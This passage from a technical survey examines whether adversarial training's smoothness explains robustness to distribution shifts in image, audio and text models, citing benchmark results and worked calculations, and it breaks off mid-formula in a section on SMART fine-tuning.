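A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening every value by 0.1 is noticeable but leaves the subject obvious. In ℓ∞ the shift is 0.1, or 25.5/255, which is over six times the common ImageNet budget of 4/255. In ℓ2 it is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8, whereas the longest perturbation that fits inside the 4/255 budget has an ℓ2 length of 6.1. (This assumes that no pixel reaches its maximum value.)

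Adversarial training at 4/255 therefore guarantees nothing about this change. The Lipschitz bound does apply, but it is too loose to help. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured had an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 57, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Even if the norm never exceeded 57 anywhere, brightening could still raise the loss by up to 5.7, which is close to the loss of 6.9 from guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

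A network may handle a shift well even without a guarantee, because the bounds assume the worst direction and brightening may not be that direction. To first order, the effect of brightening is the sum of the gradient's coordinates, while the worst case is the sum of their absolute values. For the small model's output these are 3 − 4 = −1 and 3 + 4 = 7, so brightening both inputs by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1, while an attack of the same size could change it by 0.7. If an image gradient had 150,528 values of similar size and random signs, the effect of brightening would typically be about 1/388 of the worst case. Real gradients aren't random, and a network might well have learned to rely on brightness. Still, an ordinary network with a very steep loss could handle this shift easily, in which case reducing its worst-case slope would bring no benefit.

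Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring distance in terms of the change itself. For colour, they multiply the red, green and blue channels by powers of two and use the size of the exponents as the distance. They then randomise each image's colours before classifying it. If the random exponents are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a shift with an average distance of r lowers expected accuracy by at most

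erf(r / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the largest possible drop is 19.7 percentage points. The same approach works for hue and for combined changes in brightness and saturation.

Their guarantee also comes from smoothness, because averaging over random colours makes expected accuracy change slowly as the colours change. It doesn't require a limit on the network's input gradient, but someone has to know in advance what kind of change to expect, and the network has to classify randomly recoloured images well.

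### Stability can also be wrong

Every bound so far limits how much worse a model can get, which is of little use if the model is already bad. For example, a classifier that gives the same output for every input satisfies all of these bounds.

A small change to an input can also alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images slightly so that people labelled them differently but the model kept its original answer. Some of the models they fooled had been mathematically proven robust to perturbations of that size. The proofs correctly guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, but for these images it should have changed. The researchers also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on the altered images.

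They trace the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are too robust. Suppose the inputs in a two-class dataset are all close to 0 or close to 1, while the true label changes at 0.2. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 makes no mistakes on the data and withstands the largest perturbations, so adversarial training with a large budget will favour it. But it misclassifies every input between 0.2 and 0.5. Tests on data from the original distribution would not reveal these errors, but an input shift could easily produce inputs in that range.

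The Wasserstein guarantees do not apply when changing an input also changes its label. A small budget reduces this risk, but no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget matches human judgement for every image. The 0.1 change in brightness does not change the label even though it is over six times the usual budget, while a much smaller change in the right place could turn one digit into another.

### Gradients on held-out images

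A gradient penalty acts only at the training points, so stability under shift depends on gradients staying small at new inputs. Images from a new camera are a much harder test of this than held-out images from the same dataset.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked gradient norms on training and test images while they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as many as 256 pixels per side. After roughly 50 epochs, the average ℓ1 norm fell steadily on the training images and rose on the test images. The training norm also stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training, while the test norm kept growing with the square root of the number of input values, as their theory predicts for a network with random starting weights. From this, they suggest that networks return to their initial gradients away from the training data. PGD training reduced the growth with image size,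 and strong enough PGD training removed it, with some loss of accuracy.

The gradient changed even close to a test image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the gradient norm at each test image with the average slope between the image and its attacked copy, and found that the slope was about twice the norm. Their attack changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, which is about a fifth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

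Part of the gap in gradient norm between training and test images may come from confidence, since the loss gradient shrinks when a network is nearly certain of the right answer. Suppose the difference between two logits has a slope of 20 everywhere. The loss gradient is then 0.02 on a training image where the wrong class has a probability of 0.001, and 18 on a misclassified test image where the wrong class has a probability of 0.9. If one test image in 20 is like this and the rest resemble the training image, the average norm is 46 times higher on the test set, even though the logits are equally steep on both. This effect could also explain why the dependence on image size disappears only on the training set. Measuring the slopes of the logits on both sets would show how much of the gap comes from a difference in steepness.

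The explanation makes little difference to the guarantees, however, because they concern the loss. The loss gradient was small on the training images but not on new images from the same source. An estimate based on training gradients will therefore overstate stability under shift.

Theory suggests that the penalty should help somewhat with new data. Gao proves that, under certain conditions on the data and the loss, the gap between training loss and true loss is at most a multiple of the gradient norm divided by √n, plus a remainder that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This is a modern form of what Drucker and Le Cun hoped for in 1991. It also improves greatly on an older argument that needed a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution, because the radius of that ball shrinks like n^(−1/d) for inputs with d values. For CIFAR-10, where d is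 3,072, going from one image to 50,000 reduces the radius by less than half a percent, while the 1/√n factor in Gao's bound falls more than 200-fold.

But Gao's remainder depends on how fast the gradient can change and how flexible the family of models is. Both can be large for a deep network, so the network can still have small gradients on the training images and large ones nearby. The theorem also concerns new data from the original distribution, so a real input shift can add error that it doesn't cover.

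### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training controls the loss throughout a neighbourhood of each training image, so it might be expected to do better than a penalty. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that this control carries over poorly to test images, and less well the longer training continues. In ordinary deep learning, training a large network for as long as possible does surprisingly little harm to its test accuracy, but in adversarial training, fitting the training set too closely greatly reduced robustness on test images. The effect appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

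Rice and colleagues tried several remedies, including regularisation and data augmentation, but none used alone did significantly better than stopping training early. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen something similar with gradients. In networks with little or no PGD training, the error rate on clean test images kept falling late in training, while the test loss, gradient norms and vulnerability to attack all rose. Using clean accuracy to decide when to stop may therefore yield a network that is much less smooth around new images than an earlier version was.

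In principle, a network can fit the attacked training images almost perfectly without losing robustness elsewhere. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that infinitely many such networks exist if the classes are well separated, the data are good enough and the perturbations are suitably limited. The required network size depends on how smooth the target function is. They also found that some gap between robustness on training data and on new data is inevitable. Their proof constructs the networks directly, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find one, and the results of Rice and colleagues suggest that it usually doesn't.

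Robust overfitting weakens the W∞ guarantee even before the inputs shift. The guarantee is centred on the training images, and by the end of training the loss under attack can be close to zero around those images but high around test images. Measuring this loss on held-out images gives a more realistic baseline.

### Robust accuracy after a shift

To find out whether robustness survives an input shift, researchers have to attack the shifted images too. The usual leaderboards don't require this. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack on standard test sets. The paper also examines how the collected models perform on shifted data, but a model can classify a foggy image correctly and still misclassify it after a small adversarial change.

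OODRobustBench, a later benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues, applies attacks to images from shifted distributions. In its tests of several hundred models, robust accuracy dropped substantially under natural shifts, but the models with the highest robust accuracy on the original data tended to have the highest on shifted data too. Adversarial training's protection therefore carries over in part, and the ranking of methods on a standard test set remains informative about their ranking under shift.

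The drop does not by itself show that the networks became steeper. A network can't be robustly right about an image it already gets wrong, so any shift that lowers clean accuracy will probably lower robust accuracy too. Bai and colleagues proposed comparing networks by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, and the same ratio would help here. Suppose a shift lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 60% and robust accuracy from 50% to 37.5%. The ratio is 0.625 both times, so there are fewer correct answers, but they are as stable as before. If robust accuracy had fallen to 20%, the ratio would be 0.33, and loss of smoothness would be a more likely cause.

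Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied a case in which the source of the shift is known. They started with a defence that adds random noise to an image many times, cleans up each copy with an image-generating model, and takes the classifier's most common answer. The size of the majority gives a certified ℓ2 radius within which the answer cannot change. But the cleaned-up copies differ from the real photographs the classifier was trained on, and this shift lowered its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the difference grew with the amount of noise.

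Hedayatnia and colleagues retrained the classifier on the noisy copies that confused it most. They found these by adjusting the added noise with PGD-like steps, rather than by perturbing the finished image within a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. Certified accuracy improved significantly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method works because the shift has a known cause that the attack can simulate. Nobody can run the same search for a camera or hospital that was absent from the training data.

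## Do adversarially trained models do better on shifted data?

Adversarially trained image classifiers tend to be more accurate than ordinary ones on noisy images and less accurate on foggy images. They mostly have no advantage on newly collected photographs, and some kinds of adversarial training make a model depend more on misleading cues. These results concern accuracy on shifted inputs with no attacker, and the smoothness interpretation predicts some of them.

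### What smoothness predicts

If adversarial training works by keeping the loss flat around the training images, it should help with shifts that move inputs only a little, and also with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the perturbation budget. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. To first order, the typical change in the loss is σ‖g‖₂, where g is the input gradient, compared with ε‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 attack of length ε. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8, but its typical effect is half that of an attack of length 0.1. Shrinking the gradient should help against noise of this size, as long as the gradient stays small over that distance.

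Fog and contrast changes are different because they move many pixels together in a way that depends on the picture, so they can line up with the patterns the network uses. They are also large, which takes the image out of the region that training made flat. The smoothness reading therefore predicts little benefit from adversarial training on these shifts. It predicts none when the shift changes which features go with which label, because a model can respond steadily to the wrong feature.

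Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images. If a network is nine points less accurate than an ordinary one on clean images, it has to lose nine fewer points under the shift to match it. It can therefore be more stable than the ordinary network and still be less accurate on the shifted data.

### Noise, blur and fog

The most common test of this kind is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used it to compare WideResNets after ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise, and adversarial training. These are some of their accuracies, averaged over the five severities:

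| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

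Yin and colleagues explained the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the whole image. Noise adds a lot of high-frequency content and many blurs remove it, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies.

To test the explanation, they added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 test images, each with an ℓ2 length of 4, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

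Fine detail can help ordinary networks classify images, but noise easily obscures it. In the same paper, a network trained and tested on ImageNet images filtered to keep only high frequencies was over 50% accurate, although people can barely see anything in those images.

Much of the apparent harm in the table comes from lower clean accuracy. Measured from its own clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network loses only 0.2 points when brightness changes, while the ordinary network loses 1.3. For contrast the drops are 10.3 and 14.0 points. The adversarially trained network loses more only on fog, where the drops are 14.6 and 6.3. Averages over severity can obscure worse results on the most severe shifts. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both did badly on severe fog and contrast.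 Yin and colleagues quote a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% with adversarial training on the most severe contrast change.

The choice of metric can reverse the conclusion. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but made the mean corruption error 8% worse. Mean corruption error divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate before averaging. Brightness therefore counts heavily against adversarial training, which more than doubles the error rate on that corruption, from 5% to 13%.

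A preference for low frequencies may follow from smoothness. Photographs vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones. If a low-frequency pattern varies by 10 units between two classes, a slope of 0.1 changes the output by 1, while a fine pattern that varies by 1 unit needs a slope of 1 to have the same effect. A network trained to keep its slopes small will therefore use the large, gradual patterns, which fog disturbs.

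But frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its accuracy on the most severe real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Being insensitive to each frequency separately did not make it robust to the way fog combines them.

### A smaller perturbation budget

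Adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images when the perturbation budget is small. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy, while adversarial training gave 73.8% at the usual budget of 8/255 and 82.7% at 1/255. They used ten-step PGD at 8/255, so the poor result there was probably not due to the collapse that can occur in one-step training. Many researchers had concluded that adversarial training does not help with corruptions, but Kireev et al. pointed out that earlier studies had tested networks built to resist attacks without adjusting the budget.

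They explained the difference as a trade-off. A larger budget makes the network more stable but costs clean accuracy, and beyond some point the second effect is bigger. With the budget tuned for each method, they compared adversarial training with other methods on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
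|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |

AugMix trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits. It beat adversarial training on both datasets without reducing clean accuracy much, if at all. (Gaussian noise has an unfair advantage here, because the test includes the same kind of noise.)

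Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 1 point on ImageNet-100. They used the same type of network and tuned the perturbation budget both times, so the difference is most likely due to the dataset. They chose the budgets by accuracy on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results, but they report the same outcome when they used separate validation corruptions.

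Adversarial training also improved calibration on CIFAR-10-C. The average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy fell from 16.6% to 10.5% with ℓ2 training. On ImageNet-100, the gap fell from 10.0% to 9.4% with ℓ2 training but rose to 12.4% with ℓ∞ training.

The best ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while the corruptions typically moved an image about ten times as far. For noise, the first-order calculation above explains how such a small budget can help, and why the distance to the nearest misclassified input matters even when no adversary is searching for it. If a linear classifier's decision boundary is 0.1 from an image, noise with σ = 0.05 pushes the image across it about 2.3% of the time, compared with about 0.003% at a distance of 0.2.

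Training on Gaussian noise can make a network overfit to one noise level, a problem that adversarial training avoids. When Kireev and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that all had noise with σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest at about that noise level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have about the same length, so this training does little to control how the network behaves closer to the image. Leaving half of the images clean, which adversarial training did not require, mostly fixed the problem on CIFAR-10 and raised corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%.

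Perturbing activations inside the network to approximate a perceptual distance between images worked slightly better than perturbing pixels. This variant reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy by about 2 points on each dataset, so the two methods are not redundant.

### A gradient penalty does not reproduce the gain

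Kireev and colleagues also tested double backpropagation on CIFAR-10-C after tuning its strength in the same way. They found that it had limited impact and could not explain the gains from adversarial training or Gaussian noise.

This is hard to reconcile with the smoothness interpretation. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 changes each pixel value by about half the smallest step in an 8-bit image, on average. At budgets this small, a gradient penalty and adversarial training should produce almost identical networks, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found.

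The two results can both be right, because CIFAR-10-C moves images much further than the tiny attacks in that earlier test. Two networks can have equally flat loss close to an image but differ at ten times the perturbation budget used in training. Adversarially trained networks seem to keep the loss flat further from the image, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found on ImageNet. Poor optimisation could also explain the results, since gradient penalties are hard to train in ReLU networks such as a standard ResNet-18. Repeating the comparison with smooth activations would help separate these explanations. For now, the experiment is evidence against the claim that a small gradient at the data points is what helps with corruptions, but it leaves open whether flatness over a wider region helps.

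### Newly collected photographs

Corruptions are edits to existing images, but a new camera, country or photographer changes a dataset in ways that nobody can write down as an edit. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to such shifts. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Of the models, 78 had ordinary training and 86 had some treatment meant to make them robust, including adversarial training.

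Their main idea was to separate robustness from accuracy. For ordinary models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift very well. On ImageNetV2, a fresh set of test photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the fit is almost perfect. Taori and colleagues therefore define two quantities:

- *Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy.
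- *Relative robustness* is its accuracy after the shift minus that of the same model without the robustness treatment.

Suppose ordinary models with 60% clean accuracy score 45% after a shift. An adversarially trained model that scores 60% on clean data and 50% after the shift has an effective robustness of 5 points. If the same network would have scored 62% after the shift with ordinary training, its relative robustness is −12 points. The adversarially trained model does better on the shifted data than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy, but ordinary training would be the better choice for getting correct answers on that data.

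On ImageNetV2, adversarial training brought essentially no effective robustness. Among models without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions. A model that loses clean accuracy without gaining effective robustness would be expected to lose accuracy on the new photographs too. The smoothness reading predicts this lack of benefit, since photographs of two different dogs are far apart in pixel space.

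Differences between neighbouring video frames are closer to the small shifts that smoothness should handle. Taori and colleagues scored each model by its worst result on the frames just before and after a chosen frame. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. Their average relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. The models were more stable, as predicted, but their loss of clean accuracy outweighed the benefit.

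The results on ImageNet-R go against the prediction. The dataset contains paintings, sculptures, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes, which differ greatly from photographs. One network trained with PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and, unlike the models on the video datasets, a positive relative robustness of 5.7 points. AdvProp, which trains on both clean and adversarial images and normalises them separately, reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any model trained without extra data.

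A painting keeps an object's outline but loses much of its photographic texture. Adversarial training may help because it makes networks depend less on fine patterns. That would fit the non-robust features account better than one based on distance alone. But these results are for individual models, and the network with the largest effective robustness also had a denoising component, so adversarial training may not explain all of that robustness.

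Only training on much larger and more varied datasets improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. The testbed predates vision transformers, so it does not show how adversarial training affects their accuracy on natural shifts.

### When the misleading feature is the smoother one

A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not after the shift. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier can do well in training by using the background, then fail on waterbirds that appear in front of land.

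*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed in 2022 that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. This happens with ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and with ℓ∞ attacks when the spurious feature has a larger scale.

The dual norm explains why the type of attack matters. Suppose a linear model predicts a label of +1 or −1 from two inputs. The core input always equals the label, while the spurious input equals it in 95% of the training examples and has the opposite sign in the other 5%. Ordinary training can put all the weight on the core input, with weights (1, 0), and make no errors. Moving a fifth of the weight to the spurious input, giving (0.8, 0.2), keeps the output exact for the 95% but puts it off by 0.4 for the rest.

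For squared error, the loss under attack is the average of ½(|e| + ε‖w‖∗)², where e is the clean error. The table below compares the two sets of weights at ε = 0.5. In the last row, the spurious input is twice as large, so a weight of 0.1 has the same effect on the output as 0.2 did.

| Attack norm | Size of spurious input | Dual norm after the move (1 before) | Attacked loss before | Attacked loss after |
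|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.114 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, splitting the weight between two inputs makes the model less steep. This reduces the loss under attack by more than the errors on 5% of the examples add to it. Under ℓ∞ attacks, splitting the weight doesn't change the slope, so it helps only if the spurious input is larger and needs less weight.

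If the shift makes the spurious input match the label only half the time, the clean loss of the model that splits its weight between the core and spurious inputs rises from 0.004 to 0.04, while the model that uses only the core input still makes no errors. Here the pressure to be smooth causes the harm. Spurious features can be robust to small perturbations. A background, for example, fills much of a photograph, so a small perturbation may do little to hide it.

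### Where ℓ∞ perturbations help

Wang and colleagues looked for conditions under which the effect reverses. In their model, the core and spurious features both follow normal distributions whose means depend on the class. A feature's separability is the distance between its two class means relative to its spread. The parameter ζ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.

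Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change as the model learns. Wang and colleagues replaced it with two stages:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Perturb the data against that classifier, and train a new classifier on the result.

They then tested the second classifier on clean data in which the spurious feature matched the label half the time, so it was no use for prediction. When the training data were moderately biased, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy over a wide range of separabilities. When the bias was severe, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could reduce accuracy if the spurious feature was easier to separate. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

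A simplified calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose both features have a spread of 1 around their means, with the core mean at ±μ₁ and the spurious mean at ±μ₂. Multiplying each feature by the label and averaging gives μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one. An ℓ∞ perturbation lowers both averages by ε, so the feature with the smaller average loses the larger share of its usefulness. With ε = 0.1:

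| ζ | μ₁ | μ₂ | Share lost by core feature | Share lost by spurious feature | Effect of ℓ∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 25% | Helps |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 5.6% | Harms |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 5% | 11% | Helps |

An ℓ2 perturbation, by contrast, moves each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gave it. The spurious feature is more variable because it disagrees with the label in some examples, so the classifier gives it less weight than its average alone would justify. The perturbation therefore reduces the core feature by a larger proportion, and the second classifier relies more on the spurious one.

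These results refine the earlier finding more than they contradict it. In both studies, ℓ∞ training does harm when the spurious feature is the stronger one, and Wang and colleagues add that the bias has to be severe. Their experiments used linear classifiers on two-dimensional artificial data. In these experiments, standard adversarial training gave similar results to the two-stage version. They did not test real images, where separability is hard to measure.

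### Recordings of birds

In audio, adversarial training has improved accuracy under a large natural shift. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings people made of individual birds, then tested them on continuous recordings from microphones left outdoors. The test recordings contain wind, other noise and several species singing at once.

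They compared two ways of choosing the perturbation. In output-space training, they chose it to increase the classification loss as much as possible, as in ordinary adversarial training. In embedding-space training, they chose it to change the network's internal representation of the sound as much as possible. Both methods used a single gradient step on the spectrogram, an image-like plot of frequency against time, with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations of the spectrogram's values.

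Heinrich and colleagues used two networks built on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. One was ConvNeXt-B itself, and the other, AudioProtoPNet, classifies sounds by comparing them with learned examples. Their score measures how well a network ranks the clips that contain a species above those that do not, averaged over species, with 1 as a perfect score. For AudioProtoPNet, the results on clean recordings were as follows, with the largest estimated shift first:

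| Test recordings | Ordinary | Embedding-space | Output-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| NIPS4Bplus | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Hawaii | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

For plain ConvNeXt-B, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.39 with embedding-space training and to 0.41 with output-space training. On the High Sierra Nevada recordings, output-space training raised ConvNeXt-B's ranking score from 0.46 to 0.47, but the share of clips where the model's most confident answer was right fell from 61% to 53%.

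The gains tended to be larger for larger shifts, which is the opposite of what the smoothness reading predicts. Heinrich and colleagues measured each shift by comparing how a separate bird-sound network represented the training and test recordings. The rank correlation between shift and gain was 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training. With only seven datasets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, so this is at most weak evidence against the prediction.

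Better evidence suggests that smoothness within the training budget did not cause the gains. When Heinrich and colleagues attacked the networks with ten-step PGD at 0.05, half the training budget, every network lost more than four fifths of its average performance. Output-space training had made the networks somewhat more robust to attacks at 0.01, but it had not made the loss flat across the whole budget.

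Most of the gain came with a perturbation budget a hundredth of the final size. On the recordings used for tuning, output-space training raised AudioProtoPNet's score from 0.49 to 0.56 with a budget of 0.001, and to 0.59 with the final budget of 0.1. The training method also perturbed the network's weights, which can improve performance on new data by itself. Ordinary training used neither kind of perturbation, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Training with only the weight perturbations would be a useful check.

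### Why the studies disagree, and how the prediction fares

The perturbation budget explains much of the disagreement about corruptions. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, reducing it from 8/255 to 1/255 turned a slight loss into a gain of 8 points. But Yin and colleagues found a gain with a network whose clean accuracy of 87.3% is typical of training at 8/255. Their WideResNet was larger than Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18, and the training settings and set of corruptions also differed. The budget at which the benefit disappears therefore probably depends on the network and the training settings.

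On video frames, adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary networks of equal clean accuracy, but worse on average than the same networks trained in the ordinary way. For spurious features, the result depends on the attack norm and the strength of the bias. The bird-sound study is harder to compare with the others because its data, score and training method all differ.

| Shift | Prediction from smoothness | Finding |
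|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Gain, even well beyond the budget | Large gains on CIFAR-10 |
| Blur | Gain if the change is small | Large gains on some blurs, little change on others |
| Fog and strong contrast changes | Little benefit | Losses, especially at high severity |
| Neighbouring video frames | Gain | Smaller drop than expected, but lower accuracy overall |
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | Little benefit | No effective robustness |
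| Paintings and other renditions | Little benefit | Large effective robustness for some models |
| Spurious features | No benefit, and possible harm | Harm with ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks in linear models; gain or harm with ℓ∞ |
| Outdoor bird recordings | Little benefit where the shift is large | Average gains of 0.01 to 0.04, with an unclear cause |

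## Does the smoothness view carry over to language models?

Training a language model to give stable outputs usually works, and the stability sometimes extends to kinds of prompts that were absent from training. Few of the studies measured input gradients, so it is mostly unknown whether smaller gradients are the reason. Smoothness also needs a new definition for text, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

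### Text has no small steps

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token's raw numerical form is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart in ℓ2 distance, so no allowed input lies between a token and its replacement.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training to text by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network's first layer substitutes for tokens. The loss has an ordinary gradient with respect to the embeddings, so the earlier formulas apply to them. But a perturbed embedding usually matches no word, so nobody could produce it by typing. The paper therefore describes the method as "no longer intended as a defense" and proposes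 it only to regularise a classifier.

Embeddings also have no natural scale. A perturbation of fixed size has less effect on embeddings with larger norms, so a network could resist the attack by increasing the norms without becoming more stable on real text. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Later researchers perturbed activations deeper in the network, or gave up small perturbations and trained the model to give similar answers to reworded prompts. This consistency is closest to what users want, but it involves no distance or derivative, so it isn't smoothness in any of the senses used for images.

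### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed a penalty on the largest change in the model's output within the budget:

max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + r) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The formula does not use the correct label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled data. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training described earlier, uses a similar penalty.

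Its small-budget form differs from that of ordinary adversarial training. The divergence is zero at r = 0 and can't be negative, so its first-order term vanishes and the penalty grows with ε². For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is about

½ε² · p(1 − p) · ‖v‖₂²,

where v is the gradient of the gap between the two logits. This penalises the slope of the output, weighted by the model's uncertainty, whereas the squared loss gradient is (1 − p)²‖v‖₂² if p is the probability of the correct class. A model that is 90% sure gets the same virtual adversarial penalty whether it is right or wrong, but its squared loss gradient is 81 times larger when it is wrong. Virtual adversarial training therefore stabilises whatever answer the model already gives.

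The search for r has to start from a small random step because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the input. One round of the power method then gives a good enough direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) put the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training in *Virtual Adversarial Training*.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow tested the method on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91%, and every adversarial method beat random noise. They measured accuracy on new reviews from the same source, so the result provides little evidence about input shift. In the word embeddings, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" after ordinary training or training with noise, but adversarial training moved it further away. Some of the stability may therefore have come from moving words with different meanings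 apart, rather than from flattening the function that takes the embeddings as input.

### SMART: smoothness plus a brake

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied the idea to fine-tuning, in which a large pretrained model trains further on a small dataset for one task. At each stage, SMART minimises

average loss + λ · S + μ · B, where

S = average of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓₛ(f(x̃; θ), f(x; θ)) ] and

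B = average of ℓₛ(f(x; θ), f(x; θ̃)).

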